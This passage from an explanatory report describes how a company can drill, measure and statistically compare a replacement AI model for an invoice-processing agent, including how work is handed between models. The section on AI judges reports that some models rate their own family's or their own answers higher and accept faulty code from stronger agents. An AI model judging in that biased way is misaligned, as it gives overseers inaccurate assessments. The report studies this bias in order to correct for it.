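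Only a full replacement tests this, but a bad model can also do the most harm at this stage. *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter from an O'Reilly book on chaos engineering, describes experiments on all traffic as the riskiest and the ones that inspire the most confidence. It also reports that some experiments meant for a few users spread to many more, and that engineers had to make emergency stops.

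The closest large-scale precedent is Google's disaster drill, DiRT, which O'Reilly's *Google DiRT* dates to 2006. It tests people and procedures along with software. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an account from inside Google, describes a simulated earthquake that cut off the company's headquarters. The software for tracking approvals moved to another site without trouble, but everyone who could approve anything or name a substitute was at headquarters. In another test, a data centre on backup power needed diesel. Nobody on site could find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put a six-figure bill on his own credit card. A company that swaps its model may likewise find that the new provider works but nobody present has the authority to sign its contract.

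These drills involve hundreds of Google's staff for several days, and some have caused accidental outages and lost revenue. A two-week swap in one invoice workflow would be much smaller, but it would probably still delay some payments and annoy a few suppliers.

### Running the drill

The company first chooses a workflow and a replacement model. A sensible first workflow is one that matters to the business but whose mistakes people can undo. Google excuses a service from a test that it would plainly fail, but records the service as having failed. The invoice company should likewise record a failure for any workflow it excuses, or its results will cover only the workflows that were easy to move. The replacement should be the model that the company would use if the current one disappeared. If the company is worried that a provider might withdraw, the replacement should come from a different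 provider.

Before starting, the company writes down what normal output looks like, such as the number of invoices paid correctly and on time each day, and what it expects to happen. It also decides whether to measure a raw swap, a retuned swap or both. Because a raw swap is risky with real money, the company can run the raw version on the copy of the accounting system and the retuned version in the live workflow, recording how much work the retuning took.

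The invoice company then decides how the incumbent model will fail and who will know beforehand, since both affect the result. Netflix once found that its system coped when a certain service returned errors, but later had an incident in which none of that service's servers were listed in the directory. A model can likewise return errors, become very slow or start refusing requests. Google has taken down data-centre clusters and offices unannounced, and bars key experts from helping. The invoice company could tell staff that a drill will take place this quarter without giving the date, because staff who know the date may prepare for it, which affects what the drill can measure. It could also exclude the engineer who wrote the prompts. A few people must know everything so that someone can recognize a real emergency.

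The company also sets numerical rules for stopping before the drill begins. It might end the drill if the replacement schedules any payment above its limit, if more than 200 invoices wait longer than two days, or if the daily check finds more than three wrong payments in a hundred. One named person watches these figures and has the authority to switch back. If the drill stops early, the company should record what triggered the stop and when, because that is also a result.

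During the drill, everyone who does extra work logs it. Without a log, people quietly fix problems and the swap looks cheaper than it was. These invented entries show why the log needs both the hours worked and the time that passed:

| Who | Extra work | Hours worked | Time until finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Corrected the date format after the system rejected 140 entries | 3 | Half a day |
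| Clerks | Handled invoices that the incumbent would have cleared | 50 | Two weeks |
| Security officer | Approved the new provider's access to supplier data | 6 | Nine days |

The security review took only six hours of work, but it would have held up the agent for nine days if the incumbent model had really become unavailable.

At the end of the test period, the company returns to the incumbent model even if the replacement did well, because a permanent change is a separate decision. Each unfinished invoice stays with the model that started it or goes to a clerk, because passing it to the other model would create a handoff. Staff check every payment from the period and correct any errors. They keep logging their work until the backlog returns to its usual size, because that work is also part of the switching cost.

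The result won't stay valid for long. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues note that confidence in an old experiment falls as the system changes, which is why Netflix simulated the loss of an entire Amazon data-centre region once a month. Teams may not volunteer to run such tests. When Netflix first let engineers run their own experiments, only a few teams did so regularly, and a central group later began generating experiments for them. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of what practitioners write about chaos engineering, found that fewer sources discussed running experiments on live systems than defining normal output, although both are founding principles. The same reluctance may explain this difference. A company that wants regular drills will probably have to put someone in charge of them and budget for the damage.

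## How should the results of the old and new agents be compared?

The invoice company now has results from both agents and must decide whether the replacement did worse. Somebody first has to decide which invoices each agent got right. The company can then compare the two success rates, but a small gap between them may be luck.

### What to record for each task

The main measure is verified completion, meaning someone or something has checked the result itself. For an invoice, this means checking that the ledger entry and the bank payment are correct. On the office email tasks in *EmailBench* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Sonnet used its tools without visible software errors 94.7% of the time, but only 33.5% of its tasks passed the check on the finished work.

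| Measure | For the invoice agent | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Verified completion | Correct ledger entry, correct payment | Trusting the agent's own report |
| Severity of errors | Money lost, or minutes to repair | Counting a wrong date and a double payment as one error each |
| Time | From the invoice's arrival to the final entry | Leaving out the wait for a clerk |
| Cost | Model fees plus the wages of anyone who helps | Comparing only the models' prices |
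| Tool calls | Lookups, retries and rejected entries | Ignoring them when the answer is right |
| Escalations | Invoices sent to a clerk, and whether they needed to be | Treating every referral as a failure |
| Later corrections | Errors found within 60 days | Comparing June's invoices with August's, which suppliers have had less time to dispute |

Two agents can be about equally accurate and still differ a lot in time and tool calls. Arize's *What we learned testing 7 models under the same agent harness* reports a test in which only the model changed. Arize sells software for evaluating agents, so it benefits if companies conclude that they should measure more. Each model answered 19 questions about a made-up software project, such as how many bugs were open, and did the full set ten times. Four of the seven show the range:

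| Model | Correct | Seconds per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.1% | 9.5 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.3% | 20.2 | 5.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 28.7 | 2.64 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 32.2 | 3.14 |

The best and worst models were 5.5 points apart, or about one question in 19, so the test is weak evidence about accuracy. The differences in time and tool calls were far larger. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-analysis work, shows a similar pattern. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 made 197 and 250 model calls per task, compared with 82 for Claude Opus 5.5, and scored no higher. An invoice agent that suddenly makes four times as many lookups could overload the accounting system even if every entry is right.

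Arize also ran the questions with a minimal harness. Every model became less accurate, by 3.1 to 9.4 points, and the gap between best and worst widened to 8.7 points. A full harness may therefore hide some of the difference between models, though Arize cautions that the minimal version also gave the models less guidance on using the tools. All the tasks involved only reading data, so no model could make an error such as paying a supplier twice.

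### Paired tasks and the margin

The comparison is most precise when both agents do the same tasks, because both then face the same hard invoices. The company can arrange this in a replay or a shadow deployment. In live work only one agent can pay each invoice, so the company has to split the invoices between the agents at random and compare the two groups.

Suppose both agents process the same 400 invoices:

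| | Replacement succeeds | Replacement fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent succeeds | 320 | 40 |
| Incumbent fails | 28 | 12 |

The incumbent succeeded on 360 of the 400 invoices (90%) and the replacement on 348 (87%). The 3-point gap comes entirely from the 68 invoices on which the agents differed. Only the incumbent succeeded on 40 of these (b) and only the replacement on 28 (c), so the gap is (b − c)/n, where n is 400. Its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, or 2.06 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval from about −1 to 7, so the replacement could be anywhere from about 1 point better than the incumbent to 7 points worse.

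The usual significance test for paired results is McNemar's test. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives the exact version, which uses only the tasks where the two results differ. With 68 such tasks split 40 to 28, the test calculates how often 68 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly. That happens about 18% of the time, so the difference isn't significant. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns that failing to detect a difference does not establish equivalence, so this result doesn't show that the agents are equally good. A test on ten invoices would almost never detect a difference, even if there was one.

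In a non-inferiority test, the company sets a margin in advance, which is the largest loss it will accept, and presumes that the replacement is worse than that until the data rule it out. The replacement passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below the margin. With a margin of 5 points, an interval that reaches 7 fails. (Many such tests use a one-sided 95% limit, which here is 6.4 points and also fails.) The failure doesn't show that the replacement is unacceptable, because the test was too small to settle that.

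With a gap of 3 points, the replacement clears the margin only if the interval extends no more than 2 points above the gap, half of what it does now. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the interval takes four times as many, about 1,600 invoices. Even then, if the true gap is 3 points, the measured gap will be above 3 about as often as below, and the replacement will pass only about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the company needs about 3,300 invoices, more than it receives in a month.

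A replacement can also pass and still be worse. Suppose the same 3-point gap came from 14 invoices that only the incumbent got right and 2 that only the replacement got right. The agents would then have failed on nearly the same invoices, and the interval would run from 1.1 to 4.9 points. That interval is within the margin, but it is also entirely above zero, which is good evidence that the replacement is worse.

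The conclusion therefore depends on the margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. It recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action costs much more than a review. For the invoice company, a 5-point difference means 150 more failures a month. At ten minutes each, these would take up 25 hours of clerks' time, and a manager can judge whether that is acceptable before the test starts. Anyone who has already seen the interval can always choose a margin that passes. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) reports that its 3-point margin was chosen after the data had been seen, and claims its verdicts only for margins between 2.6 and 3.1 points.

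### One run or many

An agent can process an invoice correctly today and fail on the same one tomorrow. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), GPT-5.4 attempted a set of business tasks 20 times each. It succeeded at least once on 91% of the tasks but every time on only 31%. So if the old agent gets an invoice right once and the new one gets it wrong once, the change of model may not be the cause.

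Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, sent 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They called a question reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. On instruction-following questions, the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average by 1.9 points, with 11.3% of the questions reliably improving and 8.3% reliably getting worse. Across all the model changes, comparing single runs would have shown 175 cases of a question going from right to wrong, but the question had reliably got worse in only 87 of them. Xu and Wu chose question sets that were neither trivial nor impossible for the models, so routine work would probably show less change.

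They also found a regression that depended almost entirely on the marking. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 when the marking ignored small differences in format. The invoice agent's rejected dates are the same kind of failure. If the company records both scores, it can see how much of the gap an engineer could close by making the accounting system's import step accept such differences.

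Repeated runs are no substitute for more tasks. *Stateful CARS* (2026) tested six set-ups of an agent on the same 15 tasks, which gave 90 paired runs but only 15 independent tasks. That was too few to establish non-inferiority at a margin of 0.10 in the agent's score. Two tests of a single configuration gave differences of −0.133 and +0.133. Averaging the runs of each task first, then calculating the interval from those averages, avoids treating repeated runs as independent tasks. Forty invoices from one supplier in one layout raise a similar problem, and *Argo-Bench* treats variants of a single scenario as a group for this reason. The company should generally test more invoices to measure the overall gap, but run each invoice more times to find out which ones got worse.

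### Rare, costly failures

In one set of tests in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026), an agent never used a forbidden tool in 84 runs. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 3.5%. If an agent processed 400 invoices without a failure, the upper limit would fall to about 0.75%, or as many as 22 bad payments a month at the invoice company. To lower the limit to one in a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 invoices without a failure.

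The 400-invoice test measures the gap in ordinary failures fairly well, but it could easily miss a difference in double payments that costs far more. Suppose the incumbent pays one invoice in a thousand twice, and the replacement three in a thousand. There is a 30% chance that the replacement makes no double payment in the test. If a double payment costs $5,000 on average and an ordinary failure costs $5 of a clerk's time, the extra double payments cost the company $10 per invoice, while the 3-point gap in ordinary failures costs 15 cents.

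The company therefore needs a separate, much tighter limit for severe errors, and a test set with more dangerous cases than normal work contains. *From weeks to a day* (Saberidokht) describes such a set at Airbnb, which is small enough to run on every release candidate, goes through the entire production path, and includes past incidents, unusual languages and unusual types of input. If the replacement pays even one of 50 old near-duplicates twice, the test has exposed a problem that 400 ordinary invoices might not have shown. The result doesn't give the error rate in normal work, though. Most of the past incidents also involved the old model, and a new one may fail in ways that nobody at the company has seen. A cap on payments in the harness limits the loss from both familiar and new kinds of failure, which a larger test can't do.

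### How Verint replaced a retiring model

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint chose a replacement for Claude 3 Haiku, which was about to be withdrawn. The model ran a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions, mostly for staff in customer-service contact centres. The system takes a question and a ranked set of source texts, and returns either an answer with citations or a flag that it can't answer. It works in one step, so it is easier to test than an agent.

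Eleven candidate models had passed Verint's checks on matters such as privacy, licensing and cost. Verint dropped two open models from OpenAI because they couldn't reliably produce the XML format that the system requires. It eventually chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which had the same problem until engineers added examples to its prompt. If Verint had swapped the models without changing the prompt, it would have rejected Qwen3-32B too.

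Verint next compared correctness. It had too many answers to mark by hand, so Claude 4 Sonnet marked them. To find out how far to trust it, three people marked a sample without seeing the automatic scores. On Verint's own customer-service questions, the best of five automatic measures accepted 37 of the 40 answers the people had passed. It also accepted 5 of the 14 they had failed.

The comparison allows for the automatic marker's errors. Based on the hand-marked sample, the marker accepts an estimated 90.5% of correct answers and 37.5% of wrong ones. The calculation assumes that every answer has an even chance of being right before it is marked, although the human markers passed 74% of their sample. On that assumption, an accepted answer is correct with probability 0.905/(0.905 + 0.375), or 71%, and a rejected one with probability 13%. Because the two acceptance rates are uncertain, the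 calculation is repeated with many plausible values to produce a 90% interval for the gap between two models. The even-chance assumption pulls all the models' scores towards the middle, so the published gaps are better evidence of which model is ahead than of how far ahead it is.

These are the results for six of the candidates on Verint's own questions:

| Candidate | Gain over Claude 3 Haiku, in points | 90% interval | Outcome |
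|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | −9.3 | −15.9 to −3.6 | Dropped |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 | −4.8 to 6.0 | Dropped |
| Nova Lite | +0.7 | −4.8 to 6.4 | Dropped |
| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 | 0.2 to 10.1 | Chosen for work with files |
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 | 4.2 to 16.2 | Chosen as the main model |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 | 6.5 to 19.9 | Passed, not chosen |

Verint dropped every model whose interval included a loss. That rule is stricter than a non-inferiority test because it requires evidence of an improvement. If the intervals are accurate, Gemma and Nova Lite would both have passed a non-inferiority test on correctness with a 5-point margin. Verint might still have dropped Nova Lite, because the model declined to answer nearly twice as often as Claude 3 Haiku on a public question set. Casey and colleagues accept that their small test sets may have eliminated some models unnecessarily.

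The final choice depended on price, regional availability and file support as well as correctness. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored highest, but it was in the top price tier and unavailable in three of the four regions outside the United States that mattered. Qwen3-32B was cheap and available in all four but couldn't process files, so Verint used Nova 2 Lite for that work. Verint also tried five rewritten prompts for Nova 2 Lite, and none was clearly better than the old prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku. These results all come from tests before the change, and the paper gives no figures from live use afterwards.

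### When an AI model does the marking

Verint's calculation assumes that the automatic marker makes mistakes at the same rate whichever model wrote the answer. This may be wrong, particularly because the marker, the outgoing model and two of the candidates were all versions of Claude.

An AI judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so testing for favouritism requires comparing how different judges rate the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models from four open families judged pairs of answers. The Qwen judge picked its own family's answers 16 points more often than other families' answers, while the Yi judge showed almost no difference. These figures also reflect quality, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst. When judges were compared on the same answers, the Qwen and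 Yi judges each supported their own family's answers 7.6 points more than the other judges did. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

Newer models also tend to favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions and rank all eight answers to each. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. The difference ranged from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models didn't know who had written each answer, and revealing the names reduced the effect slightly, so hiding the names does not solve the problem. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't yet show whether a model's ranking of its own answer is more accurate than the other models' rankings.

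Judges' bias towards models from their own family looks common but not universal, and its size depends on the judge. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while the Qwen judge was biased against its own by 2.8. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no family effect after removing differences in difficulty and quality, and *CAREBench* (2026) reports no strong effect. A company comparing a Claude agent with a GPT agent can avoid most of the risk by using judges from neither family, or it can use judges from several families and report each judge's result separately. It should also show each pair of answers in both orders, because reversing the order reversed 55% of verdicts in Awuni and colleagues' tests.

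A neutral judge can still be wrong about one agent more often than the other. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared three AI judges with software tests on 20 pairs of successive coding agents. The judges accepted faulty code more often when it came from a more capable agent. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, a judge found a clear improvement that the tests could not confirm. In one case, the success rate fell by 0.4 points according to the tests but rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points according to two of the judges. Most of the eight improvements may have been real, since six of the newer agents also did slightly better on the tests, but the judges' results implied far more certainty than the evidence supported. The three judges came from two providers and erred in the same direction, so combining judges from both providers would not have removed the problem.

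In the invoice example, a judge that accepts more of one agent's wrong entries can reverse the result. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct entries from either agent, but 60% of the incumbent's wrong entries and 80% of the replacement's, because the replacement's are more convincing. The incumbent is right 90% of the time and scores 87.0% (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60%). The replacement is right 87% of the time but scores 88.7%, so it seems 1.7 points better when it is 3 points worse.

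Correcting the score with the error rates measured on the incumbent makes this worse. The standard correction subtracts the 60% from the score and divides the result by the difference between the two acceptance rates, 0.9 − 0.6. The replacement's corrected score is 95.7%, because dividing by 0.3 also magnifies the part of the score that came from the judge's extra leniency. In Li's data, this kind of correction raised the average error in a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

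The company can correct for the judge's errors by having people grade both agents' current outputs on a random sample of invoices. It then subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the judge's overall result. For example, if the judge scores the replacement 1.7 points ahead across all 400 invoices, but on the sample overrates it relative to the old agent by an average of 4.7 points, the corrected estimate puts the replacement 3 points behind.

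The judge also has to stay the same throughout. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, scored one fixed set of research proposals with successive versions of a judge, and in one model family the newer version changed 59% of the top-30% selection. Scores vary even when the judge stays the same. Saberidokht reports that at Airbnb the same judge's scores drift by about 1% between runs on the same data, while engineers are looking for improvements of only 1% to 3%. Airbnb now stores each judgment and reuses it whenever the same output recurs. This makes comparisons repeatable and cheaper, but it also preserves any mistakes in the stored judgments. Airbnb also rotates judges, and Saberidokht advises against acting on any difference that disappears with a different judge.

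None of this saves much human checking. In Li's coding data, adding the judge's verdicts to 80 checked tasks narrowed the interval by only 5%. At the invoice company's rates, 80 checked invoices give an interval of plus or minus 9 points, which the judge's verdicts would narrow to about 8.6. A 5-point margin still requires well over a thousand verified results, which a replay can supply for ledger entries. The agents' notes to the clerks have no booked result to compare with, so people will have to read a sample of them.

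## What happens when the model changes partway through the work?

The comparisons so far gave each model whole tasks, but in a handoff the replacement has to finish a task that the incumbent started. Say the incumbent has looked up an order and drafted a ledger entry when its provider goes down. The draft is already in the accounting system, so the replacement has to work with it. But the company can choose how much of the incumbent's record (its messages, lookups and reasoning so far) to pass on. Experiments published in 2026 found that this record can help or hurt the receiving model, depending partly on which model wrote it.

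### Handing over a single reply

In the smallest possible handoff, the second model writes only one reply in a conversation. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tests this by having one model write every turn except the last and another write the last. It covers every ordered pair of nine models, including several from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In CoQA, the model answers ten questions about a passage, and later questions depend on earlier answers. In Multi-IF, each of three turns adds requirements on format or wording that a program can check, and the conversation succeeds only if it meets all of them.

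The baseline for a receiving model B is B writing the whole conversation itself. The effect of taking over from model A is the average difference on the same conversations:

Δ(A→B) = average of (score with A then B − score with B throughout)

The nine models form 72 ordered pairs. Switching had a significant effect at the 95% level for 16 pairs on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF, whereas chance alone would produce about four on each. On Multi-IF, the effects ranged from about −8 points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 finished conversations that GPT-5-nano had begun, to about +13 points, when GPT-5-nano finished conversations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had begun. Some of that gain came from Sonnet's work, because the score also reflects how well the first model met the early requirements.

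CoQA is the cleaner test of how earlier turns affect the model that takes over, because the passage stays in view throughout. Switching models changed scores there by at most about 4 points in either direction, but some models still answered worse after another model's turns. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the second model sometimes stays consistent with the first model's answers when it should go back to the passage.

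A company with nine candidate models would rather not track 72 pairs, so they also split each effect into parts:

Δ(A→B) = μ + α_A + β_B + ε

Here μ is the average effect over all pairs. The prefix influence α_A is how much better or worse than average other models do after A's turns. The suffix susceptibility β_B is how much better or worse than average B does after other models' turns, and ε is the remainder for that pair. For Haiku finishing GPT-5-nano's conversations on Multi-IF, the first three terms add up to −4.6 points. The measured effect was −7.6, so ε is −3.0.

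The split predicts pairs left out of the calculation fairly well, accounting for 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. Part of that success may be an artefact, because all eight results for a receiving model subtract the same baseline run. If that run went badly, the model will seem to benefit from every other model's turns. GPT-5-nano, which had the lowest baseline on Multi-IF, gained 6 to 13 points when it took over from any of the other eight models. Susceptibility also correlated only weakly between the two benchmarks, at about 0.2, compared with 0.6 for prefix influence. The invoice company therefore can't apply a published susceptibility score to its own work. It can instead follow Khraishi and colleagues' recommendation to feed stored conversations to a candidate before any switch and see how it continues them.

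### Handing over a half-finished coding task

An agent's handoff usually involves much more than one reply. Programmers often start a coding agent on a cheap model and move to a stronger one when it gets stuck, and several products have a command for this. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, tested such switches in both directions on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They used two pairs of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. In every case the second model inherited the files as the first had left them. What varied was the record:

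- The second model received the full record.
- The first model wrote a summary, and the second received only that.
- The second model read the full record once, wrote its own summary and continued from it.
- The second model received no record, only a note that a previous agent had worked on the task.

They also varied when the switch happened. The seven switch points ranged from the 5th to the 50th percentile of the number of steps the starting model usually took on bugs of that difficulty. Two directions, seven switch points and four kinds of record make 56 set-ups for each pair of models. Each model also worked alone, which brings the total to 58 set-ups per pair. With 500 bugs and two pairs, that gives 58,000 runs.

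Two formulas place each set-up m between the weaker model alone and the stronger model alone. R is the percentage of bugs fixed and C is the average cost per bug:

Quality recovery = 100 × (R_m − R_weak) / (R_strong − R_weak)

Cost-savings retention = 100 × (C_strong − C_m) / (C_strong − C_weak)

Quality recovery is 0 if the set-up fixes no more bugs than the weaker model and 100 if it matches the stronger one. Cost-savings retention is 0 if the set-up costs as much as the stronger model, negative if it costs more than that, and 100 if it is as cheap as the weaker one.

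For example, Haiku alone fixed 60.7% of the bugs at $0.40 each, and Opus alone fixed 79.2% at $0.72. When Opus continued Haiku's work with the full record, it fixed 69.2% at $1.61. Quality recovery is therefore 8.5/18.5, or 46%, and cost-savings retention is −0.89/0.32, or −278%. (The published figures are 47% and −285%, because Ganz and colleagues calculated them at each switch point and then averaged.) The table gives the quality recovered and the cost per bug for all the set-ups:

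| Record passed on | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 47%, $1.61 | 36%, $0.36 | 50%, $0.51 | 79%, $0.41 |
| Summary by first model | 60%, $0.75 | 40%, $0.27 | 56%, $0.52 | 72%, $0.43 |
| Summary by second model | 49%, $0.98 | 40%, $0.43 | 42%, $0.53 | 75%, $0.42 |
| No record | 64%, $0.81 | 84%, $0.50 | 28%, $0.59 | 53%, $0.43 |

With the full record, the stronger model recovered less than half of the quality gap in both pairs. For the Claude pair, continuing was also worse than starting over. Discarding Haiku's record and files at the switch point and starting Opus on the original bug would have cost $0.90, including what Haiku had already spent, and fixed 79.2% of the bugs. Even letting Haiku finish and then running Opus from scratch would have cost only $1.12. For the GPT pair, continuing was cheaper but fixed fewer bugs.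 It cost $0.36 and fixed 67.5%, while a restart cost $0.51 and fixed 83.7%.

Ganz and colleagues estimated these restarts from existing runs instead of running them separately. They took the result of the stronger model's solo run on the same bug and added the cost of the weaker model's part to the cost of that run. That is reasonable for coding, where a restart is another run on a fresh copy of the files.

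The restart figure also helps separate the effect of the record from that of the files. Opus fixed 69.2% with Haiku's record and files, 72.4% with the files alone, and 79.2% with neither. Of the 10 points lost by continuing, about 3 came from the record. The other 7 came from the files Haiku had left, or perhaps from the steps it had used up, since each run was limited to 150. In the GPT pair, the record accounted for about 12 of the 16 points lost.

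### Why dropping the record helps in one direction

The costs differ because an agent's model processes the whole record again at every step. A long record therefore makes each step more expensive, and the stronger model costs more to run. Opus took about the same number of steps whether it received the full record or Haiku's summary, but each step cost 2.2 times as much with the full record.

The effect on quality is harder to explain. A weaker model's record contains its wrong guesses and dead ends, and a stronger model that reads them may follow them. Dropping the record raised the share of bugs fixed by 3.1 points for Opus (95% interval 1.3 to 5.0) and 12.2 points for Sol (9.2 to 15.4). When Ganz and colleagues told Opus that a different model had written the record, success rose by only about 1 point, so most of the problem can't come from the stronger model trusting the record as its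 own work.

When a stronger model hands over to a weaker one, the record holds information the weaker model might not have found by itself, such as where the fault lies and which fixes have already failed. Without the record, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps as it did with a summary from Opus, and Luna took twice as many as with one from Sol. Success was 4.7 and 5.6 points lower than with the full record. This fits the idea that the weaker model was redoing work, but the experiment didn't vary the mistakes or discoveries in the record, so this explanation is an inference. Each set-up also had just one run per bug.

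Another study provides evidence against always dropping the records. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted an agent at set moments in 75 coding tasks, such as after its first edit, and had three open models take over, for 2,172 takeovers in all. With the full record, the second model's log of actions and results was 57% to 59% shorter than with the files alone, and the model solved 6 to 15 percentage points more of the tasks. All the models were small, with 24 to 31 billion parameters, so none of the receiving models was as far ahead of its predecessor as Opus is of Haiku. A model may need to be much stronger than its predecessor before it can ignore the predecessor's notes without doing worse.

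A company can also save the record as a log file that the receiving model can search or ignore, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did in *AgentBaton*. In one test, the large model Kimi K3 took over from the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B three quarters of the way through a set of long coding tasks. Kimi solved 37% of the tasks with the record in its context. With the log file it solved 50%, at less than half the cost. It solved 73% when it worked alone from the start.

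Handing work from a stronger model to a weaker one went much better. When Kimi started and Qwen took over after 45% of the usual number of steps, with the full record of the work so far, they solved almost as many tasks as Kimi alone and cost 62% less. That saving is somewhat overstated, because Li and colleagues treat Qwen as free, reasoning that a company can run it on its own machines. A weaker model's start also did not hurt every stronger model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 71% of tasks after Qwen had done the first 30% of the work, compared with 68% alone.

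The direction of the effect also depends on when information arrives. A bug report states the whole problem at the start. Ganz and colleagues also tested conversations in which the user reveals the requirements one at a time, always passing the full record to the next model. The stronger Claude model recovered 86% of the quality gap when it finished the conversation, and the weaker one recovered only 31%, because whichever model came last was the first to see the complete request. An invoice can resemble either the bug report or the conversation, since it may arrive complete or wait a week for the supplier to send an order number. On difficult web searches, Sol recovered 96% of the gap after taking over from Luna, but Luna's searches saved Sol only about 3 of its usual 33 steps, and the combined run still cost more than a restart.

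### Habits that pass through the history

A company can avoid handing half-finished work to the new model by switching only between tasks. If the agent keeps a history, though, the two models still aren't fully separate, because the new model receives a record of how the old one handled earlier tasks as well as what it decided.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, studied this with series of linked tasks. In the shopping series, the agent buys six products that must work together, one per session, from a shared budget. In the travel series, it plans a group trip, adding one traveller at a time. In the search series, it answers a chain of questions that build on each other. They changed the model once, after about 25%, 50% or 75% of the sessions, and gave the new model the old one's history. They compared the new model's results on the remaining sessions with those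 from a run in which it had done every session.

Models generally did better with a stronger model's history and worse with a weaker one's. In the shopping tasks, the small Qwen3.5-4B gained about 35 points when it inherited the history of Qwen3.5-27B. Across all the pairs and tasks, the change in the receiving model's score correlated at 0.93 with the gap between the two models' scores. Both quantities subtract the receiving model's own score, which inflates the correlation, so the consistent direction of the changes is better evidence than the coefficient.

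An alternative explanation is that a stronger model buys more of the right products, so its successor starts from a better position. To control for this, Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison using only pairs of runs in which the inherited history and the model's own history had the same successes and failures in every earlier session. The effects shrank but mostly kept their direction, and the correlation was 0.91. The control is imperfect because two wrong purchases can leave different amounts in the budget, but the result suggests that earlier success is only part of the explanation.

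The rest may come from habits. The researchers counted features of each model's behaviour, such as the number of words in its search queries or how often its reasoning mentions the budget. If v_X is the average for the source model with its own history, v_Y the average for the receiving model with its own history, and v_X→Y the average for the receiving model with the source's history, the normalized shift is:

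π = (v_X→Y − v_Y) / (v_X − v_Y)

A shift of 0 means that the receiving model behaves as it usually does, and 1 means that it behaves like the model whose history it inherited. With its own history, Qwen3.5-27B used 8.18 words per shopping query, and Qwen3.5-4B used 3.82. When the larger model inherited the smaller one's history, its shift was 0.85, so its queries shortened by 85% of the 4.36-word difference, to about 4.5 words. When the smaller model inherited the larger one's history, its shift was 0.94, and its queries lengthened to about 7.9 words.

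Other habits carried over too. The larger model normally checked its work and mentioned the budget more often than the smaller one, but after reading the smaller model's history it did both at nearly the smaller model's rate. The smaller model also picked up a habit that was not obviously worth copying. The larger model repeated an identical search in 48% of sessions, compared with 8% for the smaller model, and the smaller model began to do this more often after reading the larger model's history.

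Summarizing the history reduced this copying in both directions but improved the results in only one. These are the average scores over the three kinds of task:

| History passed on | Qwen 4B to 27B | Qwen 27B to 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Everything except the reasoning | 25.3% | 12.5% |
| Summary of each session | 29.9% | 14.7% |

The pattern matches the coding results, even though the models and the kind of work were different. The larger model did better with a summary, though still worse than with its own history, while the smaller model lost about half its score. This doesn't prove that habits caused the changes, because a summary removes facts along with habits. A summary can also change behaviour by itself. In the search tasks, both Qwen models searched more after reading one than either did with its own history.

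When two models alternated, Choi and colleagues got better results by summarizing only the weaker model's sessions, and only when the stronger model was about to take over. This beat passing on the full history in all 16 combinations of models, tasks and starting order they tested, by 0.6 to 18.6 points. To use this method, a company would need to know which of its models is stronger at the work. The weaker model's history also isn't always harmful. On a small set of physics problems, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 53% with Qwen3.5-4B's history and 45% with its own, possibly because it hit the limit on answer length less often.

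At the invoice company, a replacement that can read the incumbent's past invoices may behave more like the incumbent than it would without them. If the incumbent always checked deliveries before drafting an entry, the replacement may do so throughout a two-week drill, then gradually stop as the old invoices drop out of its history. It could also pick up bad habits this way. Running part of the drill with an empty history would show how the replacement works without examples to copy, and what it loses without the old facts. Agents also keep notes and other stored memory, which need separate treatment.

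### What a drill has to compare

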